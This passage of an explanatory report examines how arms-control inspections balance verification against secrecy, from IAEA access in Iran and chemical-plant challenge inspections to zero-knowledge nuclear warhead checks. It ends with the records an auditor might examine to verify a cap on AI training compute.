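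Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force on 2 July. The law made inspections conditional on approval by the Supreme National Security Council and on guarantees for the safety of Iran's facilities and scientists. The remaining inspectors left within days. Some returned in August to watch refuelling at the Bushehr power reactor. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards wider access, but Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the UN restored sanctions and the IAEA's board passed another resolution critical of Iran.

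By then inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but not the three that the United States had bombed. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attacks, but it could no longer verify what had happened to that uranium. Secrecy now kept Iran's enemies from learning what the bombs had destroyed, and it also hid any attempt to recover the uranium. Outsiders could not tell which of these purposes mattered more to Iran's government.

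### Breaking into the inspectorate

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in a car park beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites around the world. Their rented car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. At the time the OPCW was working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain and on an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Dutch government expelled the men and, that October, published photographs of them and their equipment. Russia denied any hostile purpose and called the trip routine.

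Other intruders have succeeded. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for experts who worked with the IAEA, and urged them to demand an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. The agency said the details came from an old server that it had already shut down. Evidently, either someone had copied the data before the shutdown or the server still held it afterwards. An inspectorate therefore needs rules for deleting records as well as protecting them.

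In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the agency. Grossi said the matter dated back several years. A host that learns what inspectors suspect and which evidence they rely on can prepare answers and clear out a site before they ask to see it.

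## Commercial secrets in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Most of the secrets in the cases so far belonged to governments. Chemical and biological weapons can be made with ordinary commercial equipment, so a treaty against them has to cover private plants, whose owners usually worry more about competitors than about foreign armies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, inspectors visit chemical plants every year. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001.

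### Routine visits to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows the industry that could make them. It sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents such as sarin and their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that have some commercial use but that a state could turn into weapons. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Members must declare their relevant chemicals and plants every year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026).

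OPCW inspectors visit a sample of the declared plants to check that they match their declarations and are not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals get 48 hours' notice, and most others get 120. Host government officials escort the inspectors. India's National Authority, the office that applies the treaty there, tells its escorts to clear up the inspectors' doubts and to protect the plant's confidential information.

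According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the organisation planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and had completed 154, in 37 countries, by early October. The industry has thousands of plants, so few are inspected each year. If 4,000 plants were equally likely to be chosen, each would be inspected about once every 20 years. The real selection is not purely random, but a typical company has little to fear from routine visits, and a company that misused its plant for a few months would probably escape them. The director-general warned in 2025 that late payments from members could force him to cut inspections, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports a similar warning from his successor a year later.

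A Confidentiality Annex governs how inspectors may use what they learn. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the annex has the same legal force as the treaty's main articles. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the director-general can lift a staff member's legal immunity after a serious breach. But the annex frees the organisation from liability for what its staff leak, so a company whose process was leaked to a competitor would have to pursue an individual, perhaps in another country. The annex also does not protect against outsiders, such as the Russian officers caught outside the OPCW's headquarters in 2018.

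### Up to five days to prepare

Routine inspectors visit only sites that a state has declared. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that a member that suspects a violation can also request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, declared or undeclared. Gade (2013), a chief inspector at the OPCW for nearly ten years, calls challenge inspections the treaty's most significant feature.

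The requesting state must name the site, describe its suspicion and supply the information behind it. It may send an observer, but its nationals and the host's cannot serve on the inspection team. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the treaty's timetable, which allows the following time at an undeclared site.

| Hours after the team enters the country | What must have happened by then |
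|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the boundary that the requesting state drew, or proposes another |
| 36 | The host has taken the team to the boundary |
| 108 | The host has let the team inside |

The last deadline allows up to 72 hours to negotiate the boundary, on top of the 36 hours for reaching it. If the two sides still cannot agree, the host's boundary becomes final, but it must enclose the whole area that the requesting state asked for. A host can therefore gain time by arguing, and may have five days to prepare, counting the notice.

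During the wait, inspectors can work in a 50-metre-wide band outside the boundary, where they may take samples of air, soil and waste water and point their instruments at the site. They may examine departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. An employee could therefore carry out documents or a small flask, but removing a reactor or several tonnes of nerve agent would be much harder.

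Inside the site, the inspectors and the host negotiate access to each place. The host may cover equipment and log off computers, as under the IAEA's managed access clause, and in exceptional cases may admit only one inspector to part of the site. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. An instrument could meet this limit by comparing each sample with a library of those chemicals and displaying only the matches. A drug company could then submit a sample without revealing the composition of an unreleased drug. However, the instrument would miss any weapon missing from the library. For example, the schedules did not cover the Novichok nerve agents until members added them after the 2018 poisoning in Britain.

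The host may also ask inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings or rooms at random, so it cannot know in advance which ones to clean. Suppose inspectors may enter five of a site's 20 buildings. If forbidden work is confined to one building, they have a 25 percent chance of entering it. If the work is spread over three, they have about a 60 percent chance of entering at least one of them. But a trade secret kept in a single building also has a 25 percent chance of exposure.

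Inspectors can learn more than these odds suggest, because the host must still try to show that the buildings they did not enter comply with the treaty, perhaps by letting them look in from a doorway or by lifting part of a cover. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

### An inspection that nobody has requested

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW cannot launch one itself. A state that requests one has to accuse another government, reveal at least some of its evidence and risk embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The accused government could also respond with a request of its own.

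Governments have pursued their complaints in other ways. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia in November 2026 of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called on other members to support an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. In May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that his government had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Syria never faced a challenge inspection, even under that much suspicion, so the evidence that the rules can protect secrets and still expose cheating comes from rehearsals.

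### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

Negotiators in Geneva began work on a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1980. Western governments insisted on mandatory on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union accepted it in 1987. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) recounts that the discussion then turned to civilian plants. Governments believed they could not verify a ban without intrusive visits, but they worried that inspections would expose trade secrets and military sites unrelated to chemical weapons.

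Before 1993, several governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and military sites. These showed officials and managers what visitors could learn and what a plant would need to cover. The hosts had volunteered and the inspectors were mostly friendly, so the trials were a better test of protecting secrets than of detecting cheating. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1993 that verification unavoidably put some trade secrets at risk, but that companies could reduce the danger by preparing in advance. A company that has worked out which gauges, labels and documents reveal its process can cover those few items and show the rest.

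Vaynman and Volpe give two reasons why the industry's objections proved manageable. Domestic regulators already inspected chemical plants, and many governments required detailed reports on their operations. The technology was also mature and widespread by the 1990s, so inspectors would learn little that competitors did not already know. Companies helped negotiators write the procedures that protected proprietary information. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, which restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with states outside it. American producers stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, and their main trade association supported ratification.

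### The biological protocol

Biological weapons are harder to recognise. Daley points out that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. *Dual-Use Threats* (Harris, 2019) describes Australian researchers who were looking for a contraceptive to control mice and accidentally produced a lethal mousepox virus. Their results, published in 2001, showed how someone might construct a dangerous new pathogen.

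Inspectors cannot rely on tracking quantities either, as the IAEA does with uranium. *Dilemmas of a Dual-Use Technology* reported that world consumption of toxins for medicine and research had risen from a few grams to hundreds of grams a year, and predicted that future treatments would need tens to hundreds of kilograms. At that scale, a medical stock would look much like a military one. Living organisms are even harder to track because they multiply. Given enough nutrients, bacteria that double every half hour could in principle grow from one gram to about a tonne in ten hours, so confirming that none had gone missing would tell an inspector very little.

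To learn more, an inspector would need to examine strains, growth conditions and production records, which are often what a drug company most wants to protect. A production strain is especially vulnerable because an inspector's swab could pick up living cells that a competitor could grow. In this respect it is more like an AI model's weights than a centrifuge.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft combined declarations, visits to randomly chosen facilities and investigations of suspected violations. Britain and several other countries had held trial visits to biological facilities during the 1990s and generally reported that managed access could protect commercial information. As with the chemical trials, the hosts were cooperative, so the results could not show whether a visit would expose a determined cheat.

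The American drug industry had lobbied against the protocol, and Vaynman and Volpe describe the biotechnology companies' opposition as active and strong. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the protocol would do little to detect or deter cheating and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The concern about biodefence was reasonable, since a laboratory that develops vaccines needs dangerous pathogens, and an adversary could use the laboratory's findings to design a weapon. But the two objections were hard to satisfy together, because more thorough visits would have detected more cheating and also exposed more secrets. Efforts to revive the protocol had failed by 2002.

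### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe propose two variables to explain which technologies states manage to control. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. They judge it by a technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions share a development path, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert it. Allied inspectors supervising German disarmament after the First World War struggled to tell military from civilian production because many of Germany's 7,000 factories had machines that could make both weapons and ordinary goods.

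Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Low distinguishability raises the amount of monitoring a treaty needs, and high integration makes each inspection more damaging to the host because it is likely to reveal secrets about products and weapons outside the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe apply the two variables to 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods for a total of 29 cases.

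| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970 | States can limit inspections or do without them: 16 cases, including warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Inspections are necessary but tolerable: 6 cases, including nuclear technology and chemicals | A "dead zone", where inspections are necessary but too revealing: 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology after 1953 |

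Space weapons provide some of the best evidence for the theory, because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. Early military and civilian satellites looked and behaved differently, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites supported many military and commercial activities. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1979, during the first round, the superpowers signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which were easier to distinguish from civilian technology.

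The theory works less well for chemicals and biotechnology. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give both the same scores: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and the technology is little integrated into armed forces but highly integrated into civilian industry. Distinguishability and integration alone therefore cannot explain why only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. To explain the difference, Vaynman and Volpe ask whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each negotiation. They conclude that commercial worries were less severe for chemicals, because the industry was mature and heavily regulated, but prohibitive for biotechnology.

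That explanation is plausible, but it depends on how many valuable secrets companies still had and how hard they fought to keep them, and neither variable measures those things. Vaynman and Volpe also made the judgement knowing how both negotiations had ended, so the two cases are weak evidence for their theory.

### Politics in 1972 and 2001

Commercial secrets cannot explain why the original biological treaty lacked inspectors. Governments signed it in 1972, a year before techniques for genetically modifying organisms became available and ten years before American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug. Vaynman and Volpe cite research showing that negotiators deliberately left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection. The United States had abandoned its own biological weapons, saw little military use for them and thought Moscow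 would have little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union later invested heavily in a secret programme. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) also blames the treaty's weakness on compromises the great powers made to suit their own security aims during the Cold War.

By 2001 companies had more to lose, but the technology still did not determine the result. European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept the draft that Washington rejected. Daley adds that negotiators also disagreed about export controls, which had little to do with what inspectors might see. The chemical treaty likewise depended on the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections in 1987, which came from a change in policy under Gorbachev and not from new chemistry. Biotechnology gave inspections serious drawbacks for every government, and governments disagreed about whether the benefits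 outweighed them.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable problems. They expect that inspectors could tell military from civilian systems only by examining their inner workings, and that states would refuse because this could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. They suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess, since others can observe the effects of an action, though only after the damage is done.

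This forecast is too pessimistic for a cap on the size of training runs. An inspector enforcing a cap would not need to know whether a model was military, because an oversized run would break the rule whatever its purpose. Daley considers large computing clusters harder to monitor than missiles but easier than biotechnology. Even so, an AI company has more reason to resist inspection than a chemical company did in the 1990s, because its methods are new and still valuable to competitors.

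## Checking nuclear warheads without seeing their design

Almost everything an inspector would want to measure about a nuclear warhead is secret, whereas a chemical company can cover a few gauges and show an inspector the rest of the plant.

New START did not require inspectors to confirm that the warheads they counted were real. A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, or required states to dismantle some of them, would need that confirmation. Otherwise a state could hand over fakes and keep the real weapons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two kinds of fake. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade. A geometric hoax has the right material in a useless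 form, such as rough slabs instead of precisely engineered shells.

The host has good reason to hide design details that would help inspectors verify its warheads. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a leak about how a state makes its warheads small, or how much explosive power it gets for their weight, could help others build or improve their own. An adversary could also use the information to model the warheads more precisely, which would make the host less confident in its deterrent.

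### Attributes and templates

An attribute check tests whether an object has properties that the parties agree a warhead must have. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such checks for plutonium between 1996 and 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, by Yan and Glaser, describes the system developed for the initiative, which tested whether the object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material.

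The weakness of this method is that once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which frauds will go undetected, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The US government has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium is, hypothetically, enough for one bomb. If a warhead contained that much, the host could submit a 2.1-kilogram lump of the same metal, pass all three tests and keep 1.9 kilograms.

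A template check compares the object with a reference item, often called the "golden warhead". The inspector needs to know only whether the radiation patterns of the two objects match, not what the patterns mean. This kind of check is harder to fool, and it can distinguish one type of warhead from another. In a blind test, an instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components. A match may need little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) notes that an American template system called TRIS uses only 16 numbers. The forerunner of TRIS has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas since 1994.

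But the reference item must be genuine. Inspectors could visit a missile base unannounced and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. Vavrek and colleagues still consider the question open, because a full answer depends on classified knowledge of how a state handles its stockpile. The parties must also protect the reference item or its stored measurements between inspections. An attribute check needs neither, and inspectors can test the equipment on an unclassified sample.

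### A green light that both sides must believe

Both methods start with a measurement that is itself secret. A gamma-ray spectrum, for example, records how many rays an object emits at each energy, from which an expert can work out what the object contains. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement, analyses it inside a sealed system and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail, typically as a green or red light.

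Several governments have built information barriers. In August 2000 American experts at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a barrier that checked six attributes of plutonium and displayed only yes or no for each. Russian scientists designed the Trilateral Initiative's barrier with help from two American weapons laboratories, but had not finished it when the initiative ended. They demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, using plutonium samples of several kilograms. Laboratories had turned to attribute checks largely because of a planned store for weapons plutonium at Mayak in Russia. Russia later decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted into unclassified forms. That left no secret to protect, but also made it impossible to verify that the plutonium had come from warheads.

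Britain and Norway jointly designed a barrier that checked for plutonium and compared its composition with a threshold. They tested it on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt and sodium instead of plutonium. The substitutes let Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, work on the engineering without discussing sensitive information, but the trial could not show how the barrier would perform on a real weapon. Yan and Glaser report that China's weapons laboratory completed a barrier in 2011 that checked six plutonium attributes, much like the one at Los Alamos.

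These trials showed that a machine can reduce a secret measurement to a yes or no. Giving both sides reason to trust the machine was harder. Certification, as specialists use the term, assures the host that the equipment does not leak the measurement. Authentication assures the inspector that a yes reflects a real measurement of the object. The equipment would probably stay in the host's country between inspections, where the host could tamper with it.

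### Marbles, buckets and bubbles

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check warheads without recording their secret design. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure from cryptography that convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains it with two characters, Alice and Bob.

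Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. If the second cup held 40, Alice could put only 60 in one of the buckets to compensate, but there would be an even chance that Bob would empty the cups into the wrong buckets and count 90 and 110.

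In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the three researchers applied this idea to neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead, and detectors behind it count what comes out. Normally the counts would form an image of the inside, like an X-ray. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, and an energetic neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays there. They contain no electronics, and a host can load one with bubbles in advance by exposing it to neutrons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston set out the procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*:

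1. The parties agree on the number of bubbles that a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants to use.
3. The host, who knows the design, works out how many neutrons a genuine warhead would let through to each position. In private, the host preloads two matching sets of detectors with the difference between that number and the agreed total.
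4. The inspector, who cannot see the preloads, chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
5. Each object receives the same dose of neutrons, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would let 3,000 neutrons register at one position. The host preloads that detector with 2,000. At another position, where the warhead blocks less of the beam and 4,200 would register, the host preloads 800. With a genuine warhead, every detector in the set ends up at about 5,000. The inspector knew that number before she arrived, so she learns only that the item matches.

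If a fake let 3,400 neutrons register at the first position, the detector there would read 5,400. Random variation gives a count of 5,000 a standard deviation of about 71 (its square root), so the reading would be more than five standard deviations too high. The host could hide this by preloading 1,600 instead of 2,000 in the set meant for the fake. But if the inspector put that set behind the reference warhead, it would read 4,600, and the other set would read 5,400 behind the fake. The trick would work half the time in one round and about 3 percent of the time in five rounds in a row.

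The preload also has to vary at random. If the host put exactly 2,000 bubbles in the detector every time, the readings would vary by about 55, as a count of 3,000 does, instead of the 71 expected for a count of 5,000. An inspector with enough readings could calculate the secret number from that smaller variation. Preloading with neutrons solves this because the preload then varies in the same way as the measurement, so the total varies like an ordinary count of 5,000.

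The procedure protects only a host who follows it. From a reading of 5,400, the inspector can learn how the fake differs from a real warhead at that position, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. An honest host could also reveal something by accident, for instance by placing a warhead slightly out of line. In a 2015 talk, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors straight after the measurement without developing the film. The host would then check the detectors in private for any leftover pattern before releasing them, and the inspector could compare them with the photographs to confirm that nobody had changed them.

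### From steel cubes to enriched uranium

The idea first worked in simulations of an unclassified test object, a ball of concentric shells that laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. When the researchers replaced its tungsten with lead, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect the fake more than 99 percent of the time. However, 5 percent of genuine items also failed and needed a second test.

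In a later laboratory experiment, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover to represent the inside of a warhead. They fired neutrons through the cubes at seven preloaded bubble detectors and added up ten runs. The agreed total was 1,191 bubbles in each detector. They tested one matching arrangement and four altered ones.

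Vavrek and colleagues concealed the design differently, using a beam of high-energy photons. The beam passes through the object and then strikes a foil that contains the same materials as the warhead, in amounts known only to the host. Detectors record the light the foil gives off, which depends on both the object and the foil. The inspector can therefore tell whether two objects gave the same result, but cannot easily work out what either object contributed. The stand-in warhead was depleted uranium between layers of plastic, and the fakes had lead in place of some or all of the uranium.

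Kowitt and colleagues combined a foil of this kind with a new information barrier. They sent pulses of neutrons through a foil of highly enriched uranium, representing a real component, and a plate of depleted uranium, representing a fake. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The barrier counted only neutrons that arrived between 54 and 58 millionths of a second after the pulse, or between 95 and 105, a period when neither form of uranium absorbs strongly. The ratio of the first count rate to the second was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium.

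| Experiment | Genuine item | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Philippe and colleagues, aluminium and steel cubes | Passed, with a mismatch that chance alone would equal or exceed 47% of the time | Three obvious; for the fourth, chance would produce such a mismatch 1.3% of the time |
| Vavrek and colleagues, depleted uranium and lead | 1.7 standard deviations from the reference | Four fakes, between 4.6 and 10.7 standard deviations away |
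| Kowitt and colleagues, enriched and depleted uranium | Two measurements agreed | One fake, 6 standard deviations away |

The borderline result in the first row came from swapping a single steel cube for an aluminium one. An inspector who rejected anything with less than a 5 percent probability would have caught the swap, but one using a 1 percent limit would have missed it. More neutrons or repeated tests would make the two objects easier to tell apart, so the parties would have to negotiate both the measurement time and the rejection threshold.

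None of the stand-ins closely resembled a weapon. Published models of warheads have 50 to 200 grams of material per square centimetre, while the uranium targets of Vavrek and colleagues had 11 and 17. They calculated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could measure objects as thick as warheads, taking 15 to 20 minutes for each view of a uranium weapon and about five hours for the most difficult plutonium design. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium or geometric hoaxes, and their main result uses only the two days on which the neutron source was stable.

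These methods also differ in how much they reveal. In the bubble method, an honest host reveals essentially nothing. In the photon method, the inspector sees a spectrum, and Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine several of its peaks to estimate what the object contains. They propose adding plates to the beam whose thickness is hidden from the inspector, so that any estimate would include the plates as well as the warhead.

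### Who built the box?

All these methods depend on equipment that one side could have altered. An inspector's device might contain a hidden recorder, and a host's device might indicate a real warhead no matter what is being inspected. A modern chip contains millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can confirm that it does only what its designers claim. The problem is at least as serious for AI. Baker's plan for AI treaties relies on checks built into cutting-edge chips, and cryptographic proofs about AI training would also have to run on hardware that its maker could have altered.

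One remedy is to use parts that people can examine. Other researchers have proposed computers from the 1980s, whose components are much larger. Kowitt and colleagues built their barrier without a processor or software, using about 500 ordinary parts such as resistors and transistors. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them, which inspectors could X-ray or cut open. However, changing what the barrier measures requires physically adjusting or rebuilding the circuit. The team also has not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron source.

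Random selection helps with equipment that is too complex to examine fully. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspecting side supplies n identical instruments and the host takes all but two of them apart. The inspection then uses the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at:

2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

With ten instruments, the chance that two altered instruments both survive is about 2 percent. But if a spy needed only one instrument with a hidden recorder, the chance that it survives would be 2 ÷ n, or 20 percent with ten instruments. Reducing that to 2 percent would take 100 instruments, so the host would also need to control what leaves the room after the inspection.

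In the bubble method, the inspector can take home a random selection of the host's detectors and test them. American engineers applied a similar idea to an information barrier they built between 2005 and 2008. They bought ordinary commercial parts without telling the sellers the purpose and chose among them at random, so that a saboteur would not know which parts to alter.

Building a device jointly, as Britain and Norway did, lets each side object to the design before construction begins. It cannot guarantee that the finished device matches the design, or that nobody has opened it since. Sandia National Laboratories put a later version of TRIS in an enclosure that reveals tampering, and marked its joints with a hard-to-copy pattern of reflective particles. Yan and Glaser also recommend that several countries develop a common test object, so that governments could use it to compare rival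 systems.

TRIS has identified real weapons and components at Pantex, but that was an American system checking American weapons. The zero-knowledge and foil methods have worked only on stand-ins. Vavrek and colleagues think the next step requires weapons laboratories, because universities cannot test classified shapes and materials. No treaty has used any of these systems, and Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no state had yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

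## What an auditor could learn from an AI training run

An auditor could test a developer's declarations against almost any of the records a training run produces, whereas a warhead inspector has only one sealed object to measure.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations and a developer declares one of 7.8 × 10²⁶. The run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second. At $2.30 per chip-hour, it cost about $500 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work, and names models, data and code as the information that most needs protection. An auditor checking this declaration might ask for seven records.

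| Record | Compliance question | What a competitor would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Did the chips run the declared program? | The model's design and the methods for spreading work across chips |
| Configuration (the file of settings) | How many operations should the run have taken? | The model's size, and settings that took costly experiments to find |
| Data mixture | Did the developer train on forbidden material? | Sources, proportions and filters |
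| Loss curves (the model's error as training proceeds) | Did the run start from scratch? | How fast the method learns, and where training went wrong |
| Utilisation and failure logs | How much work did the chips do? | Speed per chip, reliability and bottlenecks |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Does repeating part of the run give the same result? | A nearly finished model |
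| Final weights | Is the model in use the one that this run produced? | The finished model |

### Checking the declared total

An auditor would naturally start with the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The declared run took 216 million chip-hours. If each chip could perform up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, those hours could have produced 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly twice the cap. To clear the developer, the auditor therefore also needs evidence of how fast the chips ran.

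The configuration offers a second estimate that does not depend on the logs. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. With two trillion weights and 65 trillion tokens, the answer is 7.8 × 10²⁶, which matches the declaration. (Some designs use only part of the model for each token, so the auditor would have to know that too.)

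The auditor needs only the product of the model's size and the amount of training data. A competitor wants both numbers, because developers spend heavily on experiments to decide how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. Many pairs of numbers give the same product, so a sealed device could multiply the two and report the result without revealing the developer's choice.

Only a small part of the loss curve matters for compliance. A new model that guesses at random among 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. If the curve began at 2, the developer must have started from a model it had already trained, and the earlier operations might count towards the cap. An auditor needs only the first point on the curve to check this. The rest would let a competitor compare the developer's progress with its own, operation by operation.

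The data mixture matters even less for a cap, since the auditor needs only the token count. It would matter much more under a rule against training on, say, dangerous virology work, because a person or an automated system would have to examine the data itself.

Checkpoints allow a stronger test, because a verifier can start from one, repeat the declared work and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints and has lied about a fifth of the intervals between them. Repeating ten intervals chosen at random would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one false interval, and would cost 1 percent as much as the original run, or $5 million for a $500 million run. The parties would need to agree on how large a difference to allow, because chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice.

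Repeating the work also requires the code, the data and the checkpoints to be in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, but acknowledges that this would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues point out that nobody yet has reliable tests for code and data written specifically to fool a partial re-run. Until such tests exist, a suspicious auditor has a good reason to ask to read the code.

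An auditor checking compliance with a cap on training compute hardly needs the final weights. The weights matter if the treaty also requires safety tests, because the developer could submit one model for testing and release another. Comparing the models' digital fingerprints, short codes computed from each complete file, could show that the two match without disclosing either.

### Copying weights, remembering methods

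Two trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill four terabytes and would take almost nine hours to move over a connection carrying a billion bits a second. The training text, at about four bytes a token, would fill some 260 terabytes. No one could memorize the weights or the text, so a developer can guard against the theft of either by controlling storage devices and limiting how much data leaves the building.

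A training run's configuration might fill only a page or two. An expert who spends an afternoon with it and the failure logs could leave knowing the proportions of the data mix, how the team changed the learning rate during training, and which fix stopped the run from collapsing in its third week. Searching the expert at the door would not help, because the expert would carry this information in memory. A secrecy agreement like those chemical weapons inspectors sign might deter the expert from sharing it, but the developer would have trouble finding out whether the expert had kept the agreement.

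If such a method makes training 1.5 times as efficient, a competitor who learns it can train the same model with two-thirds of the computation, which saves about $167 million on a $500 million run. Three separate improvements of 15 percent would together give about the same gain (1.15³ ≈ 1.52), and each may be no more than a setting.

The estimate assumes that the competitor plans a run of this size, can use the method on its own chips and has not already found the method. If there is an even chance that the competitor has already found it, the expected saving falls to about $83 million. The developer's loss differs from the competitor's saving because it depends on customers and on how long the developer stays ahead.

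A cap makes efficiency methods more valuable. With a method that is 1.5 times as efficient, the declared run of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations does work that would previously have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁷, which is over the limit. Without a cap, a competitor that lacked the method could make up the difference by buying more chips, but under a cap it could not legally do so, and it would have a stronger motive to learn the method from an audit. Each leaked method would also let another party build a more capable model within the rules, which would weaken the treaty.

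### The Google engineer

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes a theft of AI know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, but included no model weights. An auditor who examined the code and utilisation logs of a large training run would see some of the same kinds of information.

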